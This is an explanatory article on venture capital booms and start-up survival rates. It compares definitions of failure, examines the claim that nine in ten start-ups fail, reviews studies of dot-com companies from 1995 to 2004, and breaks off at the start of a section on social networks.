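# Boom and bust in technology investing, and how many start-ups survive

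## How start-ups are funded and what counts as failure

In a technology boom, investors put unusually large sums into young companies building on a new technology. A bust follows when the investors pull back and many of those companies run out of money. Most of the companies are start-ups, young companies built to grow fast, usually on investors' money before they make a profit. Much of that money is venture capital, which comes from specialised funds that buy shares in young companies, expecting most of these investments to do badly and a few to earn enough to make up for the rest.

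*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) lists venture booms in electronics in the 1960s, in personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, and in internet companies from 1997 to 2000, followed by briefer ones in clean energy and blockchain. Annual investment by venture funds worldwide grew from under $40 billion in 2009 to over $250 billion in 2019.

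The number of start-ups that survive a boom is harder to establish than the amount invested in them. Published failure rates for venture-backed companies range from about a fifth to three-quarters, and much of that variation comes from different definitions of failure. Those definitions are easier to understand with some knowledge of who supplies the money and when they expect it back.

### How the money moves

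Most venture investors manage other people's money. Limited partners (pension funds, university endowments and other institutions) commit a sum to a fund, and the fund's managers, known as general partners, choose the companies. Cambridge Associates' *An Introduction to Venture Capital* (2014) explains that the managers collect this money gradually, as they find companies to back. By the second or third year, they have invested most of it or promised it to companies.

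A fund normally lasts ten years. Janeway and his co-authors say that successful exits, the sales or stock-market listings through which investors get money back, come seven to ten years after the investment. That leaves little slack, since a fund that backs its last new company in year three and waits eight years for a buyer will overrun.

Start-ups raise money in funding rounds by selling new shares to investors. The rounds start with seed, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Suppose a start-up sells a fifth of the company to a seed investor for $2 million. That price values the whole company at $10 million, including the new cash. If the company spends $100,000 a month more than it earns, its runway (how long it can operate before its cash runs out) is 20 months. Before then, it has to break even, find a buyer or raise another round.

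Suppose the Series A goes well, and new investors pay $10 million for newly issued shares that make up a fifth of the company. This values the company at $50 million. The new shares reduce the seed investor's stake from 20% to 16%, but that stake is now worth $8 million on paper. The seed investor will receive cash only if another company buys the start-up or the start-up holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

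Splitting the money into rounds gives investors a way out. Each round pays for them to learn something, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it. Janeway and colleagues compare this to a series of experiments in which the investor has the option to put in more money if the early results are good or abandon the company if they are poor. Many start-ups therefore end quietly, running out of money after their investors decline to fund another round.

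When an exit does come, the fund divides the proceeds. Chen, in *Why startups are hard*, gives the example of a $100 million fund that put $10 million into one company and receives $60 million for its stake. The general partner keeps 20% of the $50 million profit, or $10 million, and the limited partners receive the other $40 million along with their original $10 million. Even after this sixfold return, the fund needs another $40 million from the rest of its investments to break even.

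### Why a fund can prosper while most of its companies fail

As many as 60% of venture investments return less than they cost, and about 10% bring in 85% of the returns. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) quote these figures from William Sahlman of Harvard Business School in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*.

A hypothetical fund illustrates those proportions. It invests $100 million, split equally among ten companies, and ten years later has collected $300 million, a good result before fees. One company brought in 85% of that, or $255 million. The other nine cost $90 million and returned $45 million in total, so the fund lost half of what it invested in them.

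This arithmetic is also why venture investors worry less about losses than a bank would. Suppose six of the ten companies lost money. A more careful manager who recovered every dollar from them would have gained less than $60 million, whereas missing the winner would have cost $255 million. A bank has to worry more about losses because it earns only interest on the loans that go well.

Investors' returns are similarly lopsided. Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, shared data on 7,000 investments that such funds made between 1985 and 2014. According to Startup-Book's *Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016), about half returned less than they cost, while the 6% that returned at least ten times the money produced 60% of all returns. According to an article from the venture firm a16z on the Horsley Bridge data, the best funds lost money on their investments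 more often than the good funds did, but their big winners averaged almost 70 times the original investment, against about 20 times for the good funds.

Picking those winners in advance is very hard. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 the stake was worth $4 billion, or 320 times as much. In 1999, Google was just another search engine in a market that already included Yahoo and AltaVista. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recount that David Cowan, a partner at the rival firm Bessemer, declined even to meet Google's founders, although they were renting his friend's garage.

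Not every fund gets a winner. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) puts a typical fund at 25 to 40 investments and cites data from the venture firm Correlation Ventures in which 4% of financings returned more than ten times the money invested. If funds picked investments at random from that pool, about 36% of those with 25 investments would have no such winner, as would about 20% of those with 40. Real managers do not choose at random, but the calculation gives some idea of why results differ so widely between funds. High failure rates are normal for both good and bad funds, so they are a poor guide to whether investors did well.

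### Four measures of failure

The plainest measure of failure is legal closure, when a company goes bankrupt or dissolves. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US start-ups that raised a first seed or Series A round between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27% had gone bankrupt, with rates ranging from 20% in biotechnology and health care to 36% in business and financial services. They did not count acquired companies as bankrupt.

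Under a second definition, a company fails if its investors get nothing back. This only partly overlaps with legal closure. A company can close and return its leftover cash to investors, or it can stay open for years with shares that nobody will buy.

Those lingering companies greatly affect the count of failures. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied about twenty years of venture-backed companies to compare founders' rewards with the pay from a safe salaried job. They confirmed that 22% of the companies were worth nothing, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report, but estimated that the true share was about 50%. The rest were companies that stopped raising money and dropped out of the news without announcing that they had closed, so databases still listed them as private companies.

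Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf applied the same correction to their own sample. They reclassified as failures all companies still recorded as private more than five years after their last venture round. This added about 3,400 companies to the failures and raised the failure rate from 27% to 55%.

The five-year rule is only a guess about any single company, and some of those 3,400 were presumably small, profitable businesses that no longer needed investors. But a start-up that spends more than it earns can rarely go five years without new money. The failure rate among Hall and Woodward's companies was therefore probably closer to 50% than to 22%, which is a minimum because it counts only confirmed failures.

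The measure that investors use most often is a return below cost, which takes in the total losses and also the companies that sold for a disappointing price. Sahlman's 60% is a figure of this kind. The others range widely:

- Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, found that investors ended about 55% of the start-ups that received venture money between 1985 and 2009 at a loss, as Thought Economics summarises the paper.
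- Correlation Ventures found that 65% of more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013 returned less than the investors had paid, according to Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*.
- Shikhar Ghosh, also of Harvard Business School, put the share of US venture-backed companies that do not return their investors' capital at about three-quarters. *VC is no panacea for startup success* (2012) quotes the figure from the *Wall Street Journal*.

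These figures do not all measure the same thing. Correlation Ventures counted financings, so a company that raised five rounds can appear five times, and it may count as a gain for the seed investors but a loss for the Series D investors. Horsley Bridge's figure of about half is probably lower partly because the firm invests in venture funds and tries to choose good ones.

The last of the four measures is failure to raise the next round of funding. It can be applied within two or three years, long before anyone knows the final return, and it follows from the way investors provide money in stages. If nobody will fund the next stage, the people best placed to judge the company have usually given up on it. The weakness is that a company may also skip its next round because it has become profitable or been bought early.

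### One cohort of 100 start-ups

A cohort is all the companies founded, or first funded, in the same period. The table shows an invented cohort of 100 start-ups that all raised a seed round in the same year. Several of the numbers are deliberately close to the real ones above. Each of the last four columns shows the number of failures after ten years under one measure. "Dormant" means still registered, but more than five years past the last funding round.

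| What had happened by year ten | Companies | Legal closure | Zero return | Return below cost | No second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down, nothing left for investors | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Shut down, some cash returned | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Dormant | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Sold for less than investors had paid | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Sold for as much as investors had paid, or more | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
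| Listed on a stock exchange at a profit to investors | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private, with a round in the past five years | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **47** | **65** | **43** |

The failure rate of this cohort is therefore 27%, 47%, 65% or 43%, depending on the definition. The zero-return figure would be 22% if the analyst left out the dormant companies. The 43 companies that never raised a second round only partly overlap with the 65 that lost money for their investors. Three of the 43 sold early at a good price, and 25 of the 65 raised a second round but later lost money for their investors.

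The survival rate, the share of a cohort still operating after a stated number of years, varies just as much with the definition. If only the 27 legal closures are counted as gone, 73% of the cohort survived ten years. That figure includes the 31 acquired companies, although some of their buyers probably shut the product down within months. If acquired companies are also counted as gone, survival drops to 42%, and if dormant companies are too, it drops to 17%. A survival figure for start-ups means very little without knowing how acquisitions were counted.

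The failure rate also depends on when it is measured. In year three of the same cohort, 10 companies have closed, 5 have sold and 85 are still open, so a newspaper could accurately report that only one in ten has failed. Of the 85, however, 17 will close later and 25 will go dormant. This gap in survival data, left by companies too young for their fate to be known, is called censoring. In year three it hides all the dormant companies, because none can yet be more than five years past its last round.

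Censoring distorts the closure rate most when an analyst pools old and young companies. If the database adds a second cohort of 100 companies, three years old and closing at the same rate at each age as the ten-year-old cohort did, it holds 37 closures among 200 companies. That is 18.5%, well below the 27% of each cohort that closes by age ten. In a boom, the youngest cohorts are also the largest. If the second cohort had 300 companies, the pooled rate would be about 14%, and start-ups would seem to have become safer even though their chances of survival had not changed.

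One remedy is to wait, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did by ending their sample with companies first funded in 2004, so that they could follow every company for at least six years. That is still a little short, because exits take seven to ten years and a company first funded in 2004 would barely have had time to qualify as dormant. The alternative is to use the annual closure rate, which is the share of companies open at the start of a year that have closed by its end. A three-year-old company can then contribute three years of data, and nobody has to guess what will happen to it later. This method still requires comparing companies of the same age, as the official statistics on ordinary businesses show.

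### The baseline: ordinary new businesses

Under 0.5% of the firms founded in the United States each year ever take venture money, according to Janeway and colleagues. For the rest, the standard source on survival is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a federal agency that tracks employers through their unemployment-insurance records. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, analyzed the agency's data in *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, which gives closure rates as of March 2025. The table shows these as survival rates.

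| Years since opening | Opened in the year to | All private business still open | Information sector still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | March 2024 | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| Five | March 2020 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| Ten | March 2015 | 34.7% | 30.0% |

The information sector, which includes publishing and data processing, is the closest of these categories to technology start-ups. It had the highest first-year closure rate of any sector in the analysis.

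The rows describe three separate cohorts, so they do not follow any one group over time. Their survival rates are close to those from other years. The five-year rate one year earlier was 51.6%, according to Axios (2025), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) gives the same ten-year rate for an older cohort. The recent five-year figures may be unusually high, though. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, notes that businesses launched in 2018 and 2019 had the highest five-year survival on record, and suggests that pandemic loans and stimulus were part of the reason.

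The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts establishments, meaning single places of business. A chain's new branch is an opening, according to the bureau's *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, and an office that shuts is a closure even if the firm still runs others. An acquired business that keeps operating counts as a survivor, because the bureau tracks establishments through changes of ownership.

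In *Business Employment Dynamics data*, Knaup and Piazza (2007) built a cohort closer to what most people mean by a new business by excluding new branches of existing firms. This left 212,182 establishments born in the second quarter of 1998, which they followed for seven years, tracing successors after a merger or sale. About 44% survived four years and 31% survived seven. In the information sector, where the dot-com crash came in the cohort's early years, 38% survived four years and 24% survived seven.

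In their yearly figures, 81.2% of the businesses alive at the start of the first year survived it. The equivalent rate was 81.0% in the second year, 82.6% in the third and 81.7% in the fourth. Multiplying the four rates gives the 44% that survived to year four. The annual closure rate was between 17% and 19% in each of those years, then fell to about 14% in the fifth year and under 10% by the seventh. Young businesses close more often than older ones, so an industry full of new companies will have a high closure rate even in good times.

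In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample, 27% of venture-backed start-ups went bankrupt, far below the roughly 65% of ordinary businesses that close within ten years. Some of the difference may be real, since venture investors choose companies carefully and then fund them. But much of it comes from how failures are counted. A café that stops paying staff drops out of the employment records and counts as closed, while a start-up that stops paying staff can remain in a venture database as a private company for years. If dormant companies are counted as failures, the venture-backed failure rate is 55%, not far from the ordinary one.

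### The claim that nine in ten start-ups fail

The best-known statistic about start-ups is that 90% of them fail. It is usually quoted without a named study, a cohort or a number of years, so its origin is hard to trace. Similar claims circulate about small businesses. The official first-year failure rate for all businesses is around a fifth, and the Commerce Institute corrects the belief that it is half. LendingTree's analysis found that 14.7% of new establishments in accommodation and food services closed within a year, one of the lowest rates of any sector, although a popular claim puts the figure for restaurants at nine in ten.

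The start-up version may plausibly come from investors' own rule of thumb. As *VC is no panacea for startup success* describes the rule, three or four of every ten start-ups fail completely, three or four return the original investment, and one or two produce substantial returns. Sahlman's finding that 10% of investments bring in 85% of the returns is consistent with this. Someone who remembers only the one big success in ten could easily retell the rule as nine failures, although under the rule at most four fail completely.

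Legal closure does not support the claim that nine in ten start-ups fail, since only 27% of companies in the largest sample here closed. The share that returned nothing to investors is about 50% if dormant companies are included. The share that returned less than investors put in comes closer to nine in ten, but the highest estimate, Ghosh's, is three-quarters. The share that fails to reach a further funding round depends on which round is chosen. If the round is late enough, nine in ten companies will not reach it, but they will include many that were sold at a profit before then.

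The number does hold if failure means anything short of a tenfold return. In the Correlation Ventures data, 96% of financings returned no more than ten times the money invested, and in the Horsley Bridge data, 94% of investments returned less than ten times. That standard is reasonable for a fund manager who needs one company to pay for all the others, but strange for a founder who sold the business for three times what the investors put in.

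For ordinary businesses, the claim is roughly true over a long enough period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 18% of businesses that opened in March 1994 were still open 23 years later, in March 2017 (*18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*). According to Rim's account of the agency's data, about 13% of new American businesses survive three decades.

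## Internet companies, 1995 to 2002

Roughly half of the internet companies of the late 1990s probably failed. In an informal survey described in strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, people usually guessed that around 90% had failed, and a few guessed 98% or more. Investors lost enormous sums on these companies, nicknamed dot-coms after the ending of their web addresses, but many of the businesses kept going after the funding disappeared.

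### From Netscape to the Nasdaq peak

Histories of the boom often begin on August 9, 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, held its IPO. The Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, more than five times its level on the day of the IPO.

Venture investment rose with share prices. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) traced the increase using a database of venture deals. Venture funds backed about 50 internet companies a quarter until mid-1998, and 490 in the first quarter of 2000. After inflation, the average internet deal almost quadrupled in size between early 1996 and the summer of 2000.

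High share prices drove much of this. They let venture funds sell their stakes through IPOs at a large profit, and investors put some of the proceeds into new start-ups. In the third quarter of 1999, 44 venture-backed internet companies went public. Buyers were not always selective. Goldfarb and his co-authors cite research showing that a company's shares tended to rise when it added "dotcom" to its name.

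### Get Big Fast

Many of these companies followed a strategy called Get Big Fast. They spent heavily to win customers before anyone else could, and put off making a profit until they dominated their markets.

The reasoning came from economics. Some services become more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. In online auctions, for example, buyers and sellers attract each other, so the largest site tends to pull further ahead. Size can also lower the cost of each order, because a larger company can spread the cost of its warehouses and software over more orders. If either effect is strong enough, later rivals may never catch up with the first company to grow large.

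Many internet businesses did not meet that condition. Someone who buys a toy online gains nothing when a neighbour uses the same shop. Economists had argued for years about when it pays to be first. According to a study that Goldfarb and colleagues cite, the business press presented first-mover advantage much more favourably than academic research did. In November 1999, Toby Lenk, the chief executive of the online toy shop eToys, dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Walmart, saying that eToys had the first-mover advantage. eToys declared bankruptcy in 2001.

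Companies following the strategy expected to lose money at first, so early losses did not show whether it was failing. Over Christmas 1998, online sales beat a widely quoted forecast of $2.3 billion, and commentators judged the retailers by their revenue and customer numbers. The retailers prepared for the next Christmas by adding servers, advertising and customer-service staff. Sales doubled or tripled, but few of the companies made a profit, and it was becoming hard to blame the losses on early problems.

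### Why the money disappeared

By September 23, 2002, the Nasdaq had fallen 77% from its peak, to 1,185, wiping out $4.4 trillion in market value. Venture funding took a little longer to collapse. In the second and third quarters of 2000, another 27 venture-backed internet companies went public, and venture funds raised $16.5 billion. In the fourth quarter, there were no internet IPOs. Investors' commitments to internet venture funds fell 98%, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

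Companies that had counted on another funding round now had only the cash they had left. Dot-coms announced 41,515 job cuts in 2000 and 98,522 in the first eleven months of 2001, according to the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as reported by CBS News.

If Get Big Fast was the mistake, venture funds could have switched to smaller, cheaper projects, but most of the money left instead. Goldfarb and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, venture capitalists judge an opportunity in turn. Each does some private research, which gives an unreliable indication of whether to make a large investment, a small one or none. Each can also see what the others have funded, but not what their research showed.

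After a run of large investments by others, a venture capitalist will reasonably conclude that those investors know something and will ignore research that points the other way. In the paper's worked example, this happens after five large investments in a row. Each later investment looks like further evidence for the strategy but adds no new information. Economists call this a cascade, and it can last until the first results come in.

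The fee structure makes matters worse, because the venture capitalist keeps two-ninths of any profit and bears none of the losses. In the paper's example, a dollar invested in a start-up earns a profit of $10 if the business succeeds and is lost if it fails, while a dollar in safe bonds earns $3. These returns are unrealistic, but they make the incentives easy to see. Suppose the first venture capitalist's research suggests that a business is not worth funding. Under the paper's assumptions, a large investment still has about a 32% chance of paying off. The venture capitalist can expect to earn 72 cents per dollar invested, against 67 cents from bonds, and so invests. The investors who supplied the dollar can expect $2.83 back, but would have received $4 by buying the bonds themselves.

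When the early large projects fail, venture capitalists find out before outside investors do and begin to make smaller investments. Outside investors cannot tell the new small projects from the old large ones, and they know that venture capitalists are tempted to take too much risk. So when they learn of the failures, they withdraw their money, just as the projects are improving. In the example, they return three periods later, once the first small project has succeeded.

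The paper's weak point is its assumption that investors cannot see what venture capitalists are funding. Limited partners are mostly professional institutions and would have had a fair idea. The paper acknowledges this and says the assumption better fits people who bought shares in IPOs. Other researchers put more weight on share prices. In one account, prices began to fall when agreements expired that had barred company insiders, who were less optimistic than the public, from selling their shares.

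### What became of 788 start-ups

To find out how many dot-coms survived, Goldfarb and colleagues needed a sample of companies that had not been chosen for their success. They used the files of one $75 million venture fund, which opened in the north-eastern United States in 1999. The fund received proposals from companies of all kinds and turned most of them down.

The researchers started with 1,142 proposals, of which 1,003 came from businesses that planned to earn revenue through the internet. They excluded 205 of these businesses that had never launched, meaning that they had not built a website with something for sale, and ten more that had incomplete records. Of the remaining 788 companies, 376, or 48%, survived, meaning that the company or one that had acquired it still offered the original service in 2004.

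Survival varied with the year of launch:

| Year of launch | Companies | Still operating at the end of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 or earlier | 54 | 65% |
| 1997 | 52 | 58% |
| 1998 | 113 | 58% |
| 1999 | 217 | 50% |
| 2000 | 231 | 35% |
| 2001 | 109 | 44% |

Companies launched in 2000, just as the funding disappeared, did worst, although they had less time to fail than the older ones. But some of the difference comes from how the sample was built. A company launched in 1996 could enter it only by lasting long enough to write to a fund that opened in 1999, so the table leaves out older companies that failed before then.

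The same problem probably explains why only 3% of the companies closed in their first year, compared with about 19% of the ordinary new businesses that Knaup and Piazza followed. The true survival rate for dot-coms, counted from launch, was therefore probably somewhat below 48%.

Other choices also affect the survival rate. The survivors include 57 companies that had been bought, some perhaps at very low prices. Without them, the rate is 40%. If the 205 businesses that never launched count as failures, it is 38%. The researchers recorded 63 companies as closed because the owners had blocked access to both the current website and its archived copies. If all 63 were still operating, the rate would be 56%. The researchers also treated a website that nobody had updated for years as a closed company, which seems right.

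Companies could survive without much success. Only 61 of the 376 survivors had websites among the 100,000 most visited, according to the traffic-ranking service Alexa.

### How the 48% figure changed in the retelling

The Robert H. Smith School of Business, part of the authors' own university, announced in *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006) that nearly half of "1990s dot-com startups" survived at least five years. But 45% of the companies in the sample dated from 2000 or later, and many had existed for less than five years by the end of 2004. The paper's separate estimate for companies of the same age is that 53% survived five years. This is close to the announced figure, so the mix-up makes little difference.

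Presenting the sample as typical of venture-backed companies is more misleading. An article in strategy+business that Kirsch co-wrote correctly describes the companies as seeking venture capital, but a reader could easily assume that they got it. Only 14% did. Another 27% raised money from other private investors, such as wealthy individuals, and 59% had no recorded outside investment. The 48% is mainly a survival rate for small internet businesses that venture funds turned down.

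### Funding made little difference to survival

The researchers compared funded and unfunded companies to test whether money helped them survive. Among the 478 companies with no outside investment, 47% survived. The rate was 41% for companies that raised up to $1.1 million, 43% for those that raised $1.2 million to $9.2 million, and 49% for the next group, which raised up to $25 million. Of the 40 companies that raised more than $25 million, 67% survived, but few companies launched after 2000 raised that much. After the researchers adjusted for launch year, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

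The result was the same for venture capital specifically. In any given year, venture-backed companies were about 23% less likely to close than the others, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The sample included only about a hundred venture-backed companies, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

Even so, the result is surprising, because venture funds try to choose the best companies and then help run them. One possible explanation is that funds also close companies that an owner would keep open. A website that earns its founder a decent living is a success for the founder, but a fund that needs a large exit may prefer to shut it down and recover the remaining cash.

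The researchers therefore also looked at investors' returns. They found 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million each, $2.92 billion in total, and treated these as the companies pursuing Get Big Fast. Half of them, 69, had closed. Another 17 had been sold or listed, for an average of $72.6 million, and 52 were still private. Investors lost 44.5% a year on the 86 companies with a known outcome. If all 52 private companies sold for the same average price as the 17, the return on the whole group would be 11.1% a year. The researchers consider this optimistic.

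Get Big Fast may still have been a good bet for investors as a whole, because the strategy aimed at a few enormous winners and a group of 138 companies may not contain one. According to the paper, a single $10 billion success, on the scale of Amazon or eBay, would have brought the group up to normal venture returns. The paper also cites a study of 435 venture-backed dot-coms in which each dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of that gain came from a handful of investments made by 1997, and investors who arrived later generally did badly.

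### Other counts, and why they disagree

VentureOne, a research firm that tracked venture deals, counted only companies that had received venture money. Datamation reported in about 2002 that, by VentureOne's count, 22% of the 1,842 companies first funded in 1999 had already gone out of business. The figure was 18% for companies first funded in 2000 and averaged 15% for those first funded between 1992 and 1998.

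The gap between 22% and 15% understates how much faster the 1999 companies were closing, because the older companies had had much more time to close. If VentureOne made its count in 2002, the 1999 companies had been closing at roughly 8% a year and the older ones at roughly 2%. Not all of these companies were dot-coms. Among those first funded in 1999 and 2000, over 27% of those selling products and services had closed, compared with 20% in information technology and 9% in health care.

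Newspapers more often quoted Webmergers, a San Francisco research firm that tracked internet company closures. According to ClickZ's *210 Dot-coms Closed in 2000, E-Commerce Leads the Way*, the firm recorded 210 closures in 2000, 121 of them in the last three months. By June 2002, the total had reached at least 862, according to CRN's *Dot-com Shutdown Pace Slows, Signaling Shakeout Is Ebbing*. Closures fell from 345 in the first half of 2001 to 93 in the first half of 2002.

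This tally is not a reliable basis for a failure rate across all internet companies. Pinsent Masons, a law firm with a technology news service, explained that Webmergers tracked only "substantial" companies with significant funding. The 862 closures equal 9% to 12% of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies that Webmergers estimated existed worldwide, according to Internet News' *Q1 Shutdowns and Bankruptcies Decline*. But that estimate seems to include many smaller companies, whose closures Webmergers didn't count. Pinsent Masons later misreported Webmergers' average of 44 closures a month during the worst period as a failure rate of 44% a month, which would have left fewer than one company in a thousand after a year.

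The tally of closures also left out acquisitions, which were far more common. In late 2000, the president of Webmergers told Hits Daily Double that buyers had acquired more than 1,000 internet companies since 1998, some of them clearly at distressed prices. Webmergers later estimated that about 5,000 had closed or been acquired between 2000 and 2003. *Tuning into the Digital Channel* (Kauffman and Wang, 2008) cites this estimate correctly in the body, but its abstract describes all 5,000 as failures. Since Webmergers had found only 862 closures by mid-2002, most of the 5,000 were probably acquisitions.

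Companies that reached an IPO are easier to follow because they have to publish accounts. *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* (Cockburn and Wagner, 2007) tracked 356 internet and software companies that listed on the Nasdaq exchange between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 37% were still trading and 38% had merged with other companies. The exchange had removed the remaining 25% for business failure, which meant either bankruptcy or a share price persistently below $1. Some of the removed companies may have carried on as private businesses. Nasdaq removed 28% of internet service companies for business failure, compared with 19% of ordinary software makers.

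Kauffman and Wang used a narrower definition of an internet company, requiring at least 90% of revenue to come from the internet. They studied 130 such companies that went public between 1996 and 2005. By mid-2006, 25 had gone bankrupt, been liquidated or ended their internet business, 63 had merged or been acquired, and 42 remained. To identify distressed sales among the 63, they looked for companies whose revenue had dropped by at least 20% in the year before the deal, and found 12. Counting those as failures raises the failure rate from 19% to 28%.

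Kauffman and Wang also found that companies with more employees were more likely to go bankrupt soon after their IPO, although this effect faded with time. This partly supports the view that growing too quickly was dangerous.

The table sets these counts side by side, treating acquired companies separately.

| Source | Companies | Counted in | Closed or delisted | Acquired or merged | Still independent |
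|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and colleagues | 788 launched dot-coms that sought venture money | End of 2004 | 52% | 7% | 40% |
| VentureOne | 1,842 companies first funded in 1999 | About 2002 | 22% | Up to 18% | At least 60% |
| Cockburn and Wagner | 356 companies with IPOs in 1998–2001 | March 2005 | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| Kauffman and Wang | 130 companies with IPOs in 1996–2005 | Mid-2006 | 19% | 48% | 32% |

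VentureOne's figures are approximate because Datamation gave only the combined share of companies that had been sold or listed, which was 18%.

Much of the difference between 52% and 22% comes from timing. Of the companies in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample that launched in 1999, 25% had closed by the end of 2001 and 36% by the end of 2002. VentureOne counted at about that time, when many companies were still living on money they had raised during the boom. Its sample also included health-care companies, which rarely closed. Hall and Woodward also found that a venture database can list a company as private long after it has stopped doing business, whereas Goldfarb and colleagues checked whether each company's website was still in use.

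In each of the three studies that followed companies until 2004 or later, between 32% and 40% of the companies were still independent at the end. The public companies closed less often mainly because more of them found buyers. A listed company usually had customers, staff and a known brand to sell even if it was losing money, while a small website that ran out of cash had little that a buyer would want. Public dot-coms therefore had a much higher survival rate than small private ones only if acquisitions count as survival.

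### Closures in earlier new industries

The dot-coms' 48% survival rate was lower than that of new manufacturing companies, about two-thirds of which survive five years. But most manufacturers enter industries that already exist, so Goldfarb and colleagues thought it fairer to compare the dot-coms with the early companies in other new industries, many of which went through a shakeout, when many companies leave at once. They took their figures from Kenneth Simons's doctoral thesis on American manufacturers.

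| Industry | Period | Average annual closure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | 2000–2004 | 14% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Cars | 1910–1919 | 18% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres, shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Tyres | 1922–1931 | 19% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Penicillin | 1955–1978 | 6.1% |

Only penicillin producers closed at a clearly lower rate than the dot-coms. The worst year in the dot-com sample was 2004, when 19% of the remaining companies closed, compared with 30% of tyre makers in 1921. By 2004 the press had mostly stopped covering the bust, but small companies were still closing.

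The closure rates in the table are only roughly comparable. The dot-com rate may be too low because one person can keep a small website running in the evenings for very little money, while a car maker needs a factory and workers and cannot easily stay open once sales dry up. It may instead be too high because the sample contains almost no companies that started after 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues found that leaving out later entrants at least doubled the television industry's measured closure rate. The figures are good enough to show that the dot-com closure rate was not unusually high, but not to rank it precisely against the others.

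### The argument that there were too few dot-coms

Goldfarb and colleagues argue from these survival rates that the boom produced too few internet companies. In their view, the same money would have done more good if investors had spread it over more companies.

A belief in Get Big Fast could have reduced the number of start-ups in several ways. An entrepreneur who saw that a rival had already raised $50 million might have decided that the market was taken and never started. Heavy spending by funded companies drove up programmers' pay, which made small projects more expensive. When the large companies failed, investors withdrew from the whole field, including the cheaper projects that might have worked. With fewer competitors than there should have been, the companies that did start would have found it easier to survive.

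If the boom had instead tempted many people into hopeless businesses, closure rates should have been unusually high, and they were not. But the authors admit that the high survival rate is the only direct evidence for the argument, and it has other possible explanations. Small websites are cheap to keep open, and the sample missed many companies that failed early. The number of internet companies receiving venture money also rose almost tenfold in under two years, which is hard to describe as a shortage. The authors could reply that too many of those companies were pursuing the same few markets with the same plan, but showing this would require evidence about the businesses people decided not to start, which hardly exists.

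### Webvan and FreshDirect

Goldfarb and colleagues use online groceries as an example. Webvan, which started in 1996, planned to deliver groceries across the United States. In the first half of 1999, it had revenue of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract with the engineering company Bechtel for 26 highly automated distribution centres, modelled on a still unproven pilot centre in Oakland, California. Webvan went public the same year.

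Webvan built three of the centres, according to strategy+business. Each could handle as much business as 18 ordinary grocery stores but ran at 30% to 40% of capacity. A warehouse costs about the same to own whether or not it is busy, so at 35% of capacity each order had to cover almost three times as much of that cost as it would have at full capacity. Webvan's costs were well above a conventional grocer's, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2001.

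FreshDirect sold groceries online in much the same way, but served only the New York area, from a single centre in Queens. Disappointing demand would therefore have left it with one underused building rather than a national network of them. It spent its early years improving how it prepared orders. By 2006, it had 250,000 customers and an estimated $150 million in annual sales, and had recently become profitable.

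Comparing Webvan with FreshDirect makes the case for starting small look stronger than it is. FreshDirect was chosen for the comparison after it had succeeded, and it could learn from Webvan's mistakes. It also operated in New York, an unusually good city for deliveries because millions of customers live close together. Amazon, by contrast, expanded aggressively and became the leading internet retailer, though it did not make a full-year profit until 2003.

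FreshDirect also never became the kind of company that Webvan's investors had hoped for. In late 2020, the Dutch supermarket group Ahold Delhaize and the investment firm Centerbridge agreed to buy it for a reported $408 million, according to Food Trade News' *ADUSA Will Sell FreshDirect To Ultrafast Delivery Service Getir* (2023). Ahold Delhaize had hoped to strengthen its online business but decided to sell less than three years after the purchase (Wahba, 2023). When Getir, a Turkish delivery company, completed its acquisition in December 2023, FreshDirect still delivered only in greater New York, from one centre in the Bronx with 400 trucks, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Turkish rapid delivery specialist Getir announces completion of acquisition* (2023).

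## Social networks, 2003 to 2013

Venture investors returned to consumer websites within a few years of the dot-com crash, and social networks were among their favourites. *Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) defines a social network as a site where people create a profile, list the other members they know and browse those members' lists. The first one, SixDegrees, opened in 1997 and attracted millions of users, but closed in 2000 without finding a workable business. Its founder later said it had launched too early, when few members had many friends who were online. Within a few years there were hundreds of such sites, including one for dogs and one for cats.

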